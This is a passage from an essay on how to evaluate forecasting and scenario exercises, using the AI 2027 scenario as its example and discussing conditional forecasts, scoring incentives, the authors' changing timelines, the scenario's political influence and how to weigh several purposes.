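One remedy is to publish a separate forecast for each policy. In the backup example, the forecasters could say that the chance of harm is 40% without a backup and 10% with one. Publishing these forecasts might persuade the ministry to buy the backup, but both numbers could still be right. The format also partly answers Huang, because it shows readers what they can change.

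These forecasts also have limits. Nobody can score the forecast for the policy that the government rejects, and the forecasts can mislead because governments don't choose policies at random. Suppose half of all years are dangerous and half are safe. A backup halves the chance of harm, from 60% to 30% in dangerous years and from 10% to 5% in safe ones. The ministry can usually see danger coming, so it buys the backup in 90% of dangerous years and only 10% of safe ones.

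| | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Years with the backup | 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5% |
| Years without it | 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15% |

Both figures are accurate, but a minister who compared them would conclude that the backup nearly doubled the risk. Organisers can prevent this mistake by asking forecasters to imagine that the ministry chooses by lottery. Forecasters would then have to ignore what the ministry's choice normally reveals about the danger.

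Conditional forecasts can also give forecasters a reason to steer the decision. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of harm is 50% without the backup and 10% with it, and organisers will score only the forecast for the policy the ministry chooses. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 without the backup and 0.09 with it, so she benefits from frightening the ministry into buying it, even if it costs more than it is worth. Organisers can reduce this temptation by not tying her pay to forecasts that affect the choice.

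The two endings of *AI 2027* depict racing and slowing down, but they don't forecast the results of those policies. Lifland told AXRP that the hopeful ending shows what might happen if things go well, and that humanity gets lucky in it. The team tried to write an ending in which humanity could slow down for much longer, but couldn't make the politics seem realistic. A reader who compares the endings may therefore think that a slowdown of a few months would be enough, which the team didn't believe.

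AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* separates prediction from recommendation more clearly than the team's previous scenario did. In it, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the plan a recommendation, though one plausible enough to aim for. An evaluator should ask whether the plan would work if adopted, and whether publishing it made adoption more likely. If superintelligence arrives in 2031 because nobody adopted the plan, that won't show that the plan was bad.

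Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it's worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is reasonable, but a funder who wanted to change policy soon might have preferred a less ambitious plan with a better chance of being adopted. Lawfare reports that he has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. If he records each estimate with a date, an evaluator can at least check how well he predicted his own influence.

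### When the authors changed their dates

In late 2025, Kokotajlo said his timeline had lengthened. Marcus announced that the doomsday scenario had "officially been postponed" and described Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as angry at having been misled. People more sympathetic to the team saw a forecaster honestly changing his mind. In April 2026, the team shortened its timelines again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

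The change in late 2025 was smaller than the word "postponed" suggests. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had moved from 2028 to about 2030, but that the single most likely date was still around 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. Marcus went much further, saying it would not arrive during President Trump's second term, but a later median doesn't support that degree of certainty.

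Changing a forecast doesn't show that the original was bad. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. She thinks there is a 40% chance that news over the next year will raise her estimate to 80%, and a 60% chance that it will lower it to 30%. Her average future estimate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%, or 50%, so her current forecast is consistent with what she expects to learn. Yet she will probably have to announce a later forecast, even if she makes no mistakes.

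Repeated changes in one direction are more worrying. If a forecaster had the same 60% chance of delaying her date each year, the chance of eight delays in a row would be only about 1.7% (0.6⁸), so an evaluator should suspect that she was too optimistic all along. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier, so their direction is little evidence of bias either way.

The reason for a change also matters. Lifland accepts that critics found problems in the team's timeline model and says the team adjusted it in response. A forecaster can be blamed for a modelling mistake that someone could have caught before publication, but not for failing to foresee new evidence. To separate the two, the team could run its corrected model using only the data available in April 2025. If the original model gave 2028, and the corrected one gave 2029 with the old data and 2030 with the new data, half of the delay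 would be due to the mistake.

The authors did warn readers that the date was uncertain. Scott Alexander gave *Introducing AI 2027* the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". According to the text that Manuel reposted, the rapid advances the authors described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. But the year was in the title, which is all many people see. Krishnan's reported anger is therefore better evidence of a failure to communicate than of a failed forecast. To find out how many people misunderstood, an evaluator could ask a sample of readers what chance they think the authors gave to superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

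### Who read it and what they did

The scenario reached powerful people. Axios reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it, and Vance confirmed this in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

One critic concluded that *AI 2027* had completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously. Another reader thought it was a great success that a vice president would even discuss one. Both were guessing at the scenario's effect from a single answer, without knowing what Vance would have said before he read *AI 2027*. American officials had treated new technology as a contest with China for years, so he might well have given the same answer without reading it. An evaluator would need his earlier statements about AI, and preferably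 notes from the staff who briefed him.

Marcus claims a much larger effect. He says that the US has built its national policy on the idea that human-level AI is imminent, and that many of the scenario's talking points have resonated in Washington. But *AI 2027* itself notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years. Officials could have got the idea from them, or from people who had never read the scenario. The similarity would be stronger evidence of influence if officials had adopted something distinctive to the scenario, such as a particular safeguard, soon after reading it.

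Evaluators should also separate the effects the authors wanted from those they didn't. If the scenario persuaded officials that China was about to steal the best American AI, they might have tightened security, sped up the race, or both. An evaluator who counted all of this as influence would give the authors credit for a result they feared. The same standard of evidence should apply to good and bad effects. Supporters can't treat Vance's reading of the scenario as proof that it made AI safer while demanding official documents before they accept that it encouraged a race.

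The effect on public debate is easier to trace. Lifland told AXRP that the reaction was roughly at the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and some of the criticism helped the team correct its timeline model. However, Lifland was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario. Kokotajlo told Sun that about 15 people had entered the contest for alternative scenarios, mostly with weak entries.

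### Evaluating an exercise when people want different things

Funders, authors and participants should write down what they want from the exercise before it begins. They can do this separately, because a joint statement may hide their disagreements in vague language. Critics usually appear after publication, but organisers can invite likely critics to say in advance what harm they fear. For *AI 2027*, somebody like Huang might have predicted that readers would feel powerless, and the authors could then have measured whether they did.

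The evaluator should then give a verdict on each purpose. For *AI 2027*, the results so far would look something like this.

| Purpose | Evidence | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | Progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace by the team's own grading | Fairly good on early trends, too early for the main claims |
| A broad conversation | Wide attention and useful criticism, but few good alternative scenarios | Partly achieved |
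| Helping people prepare | No comparison of readers' plans before and after | Unknown |
| Not bringing the feared events closer | Worries about racing and fundraising, but no measured effect | Unknown |

An overall score requires weights, and people can reasonably disagree about them. Suppose a forecasting panel and a detailed scenario receive the following invented scores out of 10.

| | Accuracy | Better decisions | Public debate | Funder's overall score | Author's overall score |
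|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panel | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Detailed scenario | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

The funder gives accuracy 50% of the weight, better decisions 30% and public debate 20%. The author gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The funder therefore prefers the panel and the author prefers the scenario, although they agree on every score. If decisions keep 30% of the weight, the scenario has the higher total whenever public debate gets more than 24%. Publishing this threshold would be more helpful than declaring a winner, because readers can compare it with the weight they would give public debate.

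Each score needs a fixed meaning, or an evaluator could change the ranking by marking one purpose more generously. An 8 for accuracy might mean that the panel's error was 20% smaller than a trend line's, and a 9 for debate might mean that outsiders published ten serious alternatives. Serious harm should stay outside the average, because a lively public debate wouldn't make up for a scenario that had started an arms race.

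Fully independent evaluators may be hard to find in a small field. The AI Futures Project thanks even Marcus for reviewing drafts. Supporters and critics could each nominate an evaluator, and the two could grade the same evidence separately before comparing answers. The evaluators should disclose past work with the authors and publish any remaining disagreement.

### Whether organisers can retreat to another aim

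Sceptics may say that no exercise can fail under this approach. If the forecasts are wrong, the organisers can say they wanted a debate, and if no debate follows, they can say the work clarified their own thinking. Recording several purposes beforehand doesn't prevent this, because even a worthless exercise will probably pass at least one of six tests by luck.

Organisers can reduce the problem by naming one main purpose in advance, as medical researchers do with the main outcome of a trial. If a worthless exercise had a one-in-five chance of passing each of six tests, it would fail its main test 80% of the time. If it also had to pass at least three of the six, its chance of success would fall below 10%. Accuracy should be the main test for *AI 2027*, given the AI Futures Project's own ranking. If the scenario's central predictions fail, the team could still cite the public conversation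 as a benefit, but it shouldn't call the project a success overall.

Choosing a main purpose helps only if the exercise can fail to achieve it. "Start a conversation" is too easy because a single critical blog post would be enough, while "get at least five detailed alternative scenarios from people who disagree with us within a year" is much harder. Organisers may also have good reasons to change their aims, for example if a new law makes the original question irrelevant. If they do, they should publish the date and the reason, and evaluators should still report how the exercise did on the old aim.

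Critics can make the opposite mistake and judge an exercise only by the aim it missed. A good exercise with an 80% chance of meeting each of six independent aims has a 74% chance of missing at least one. Someone who looks only for failures will therefore condemn most exercises this good, so critics should also say beforehand which failure would matter most to them.
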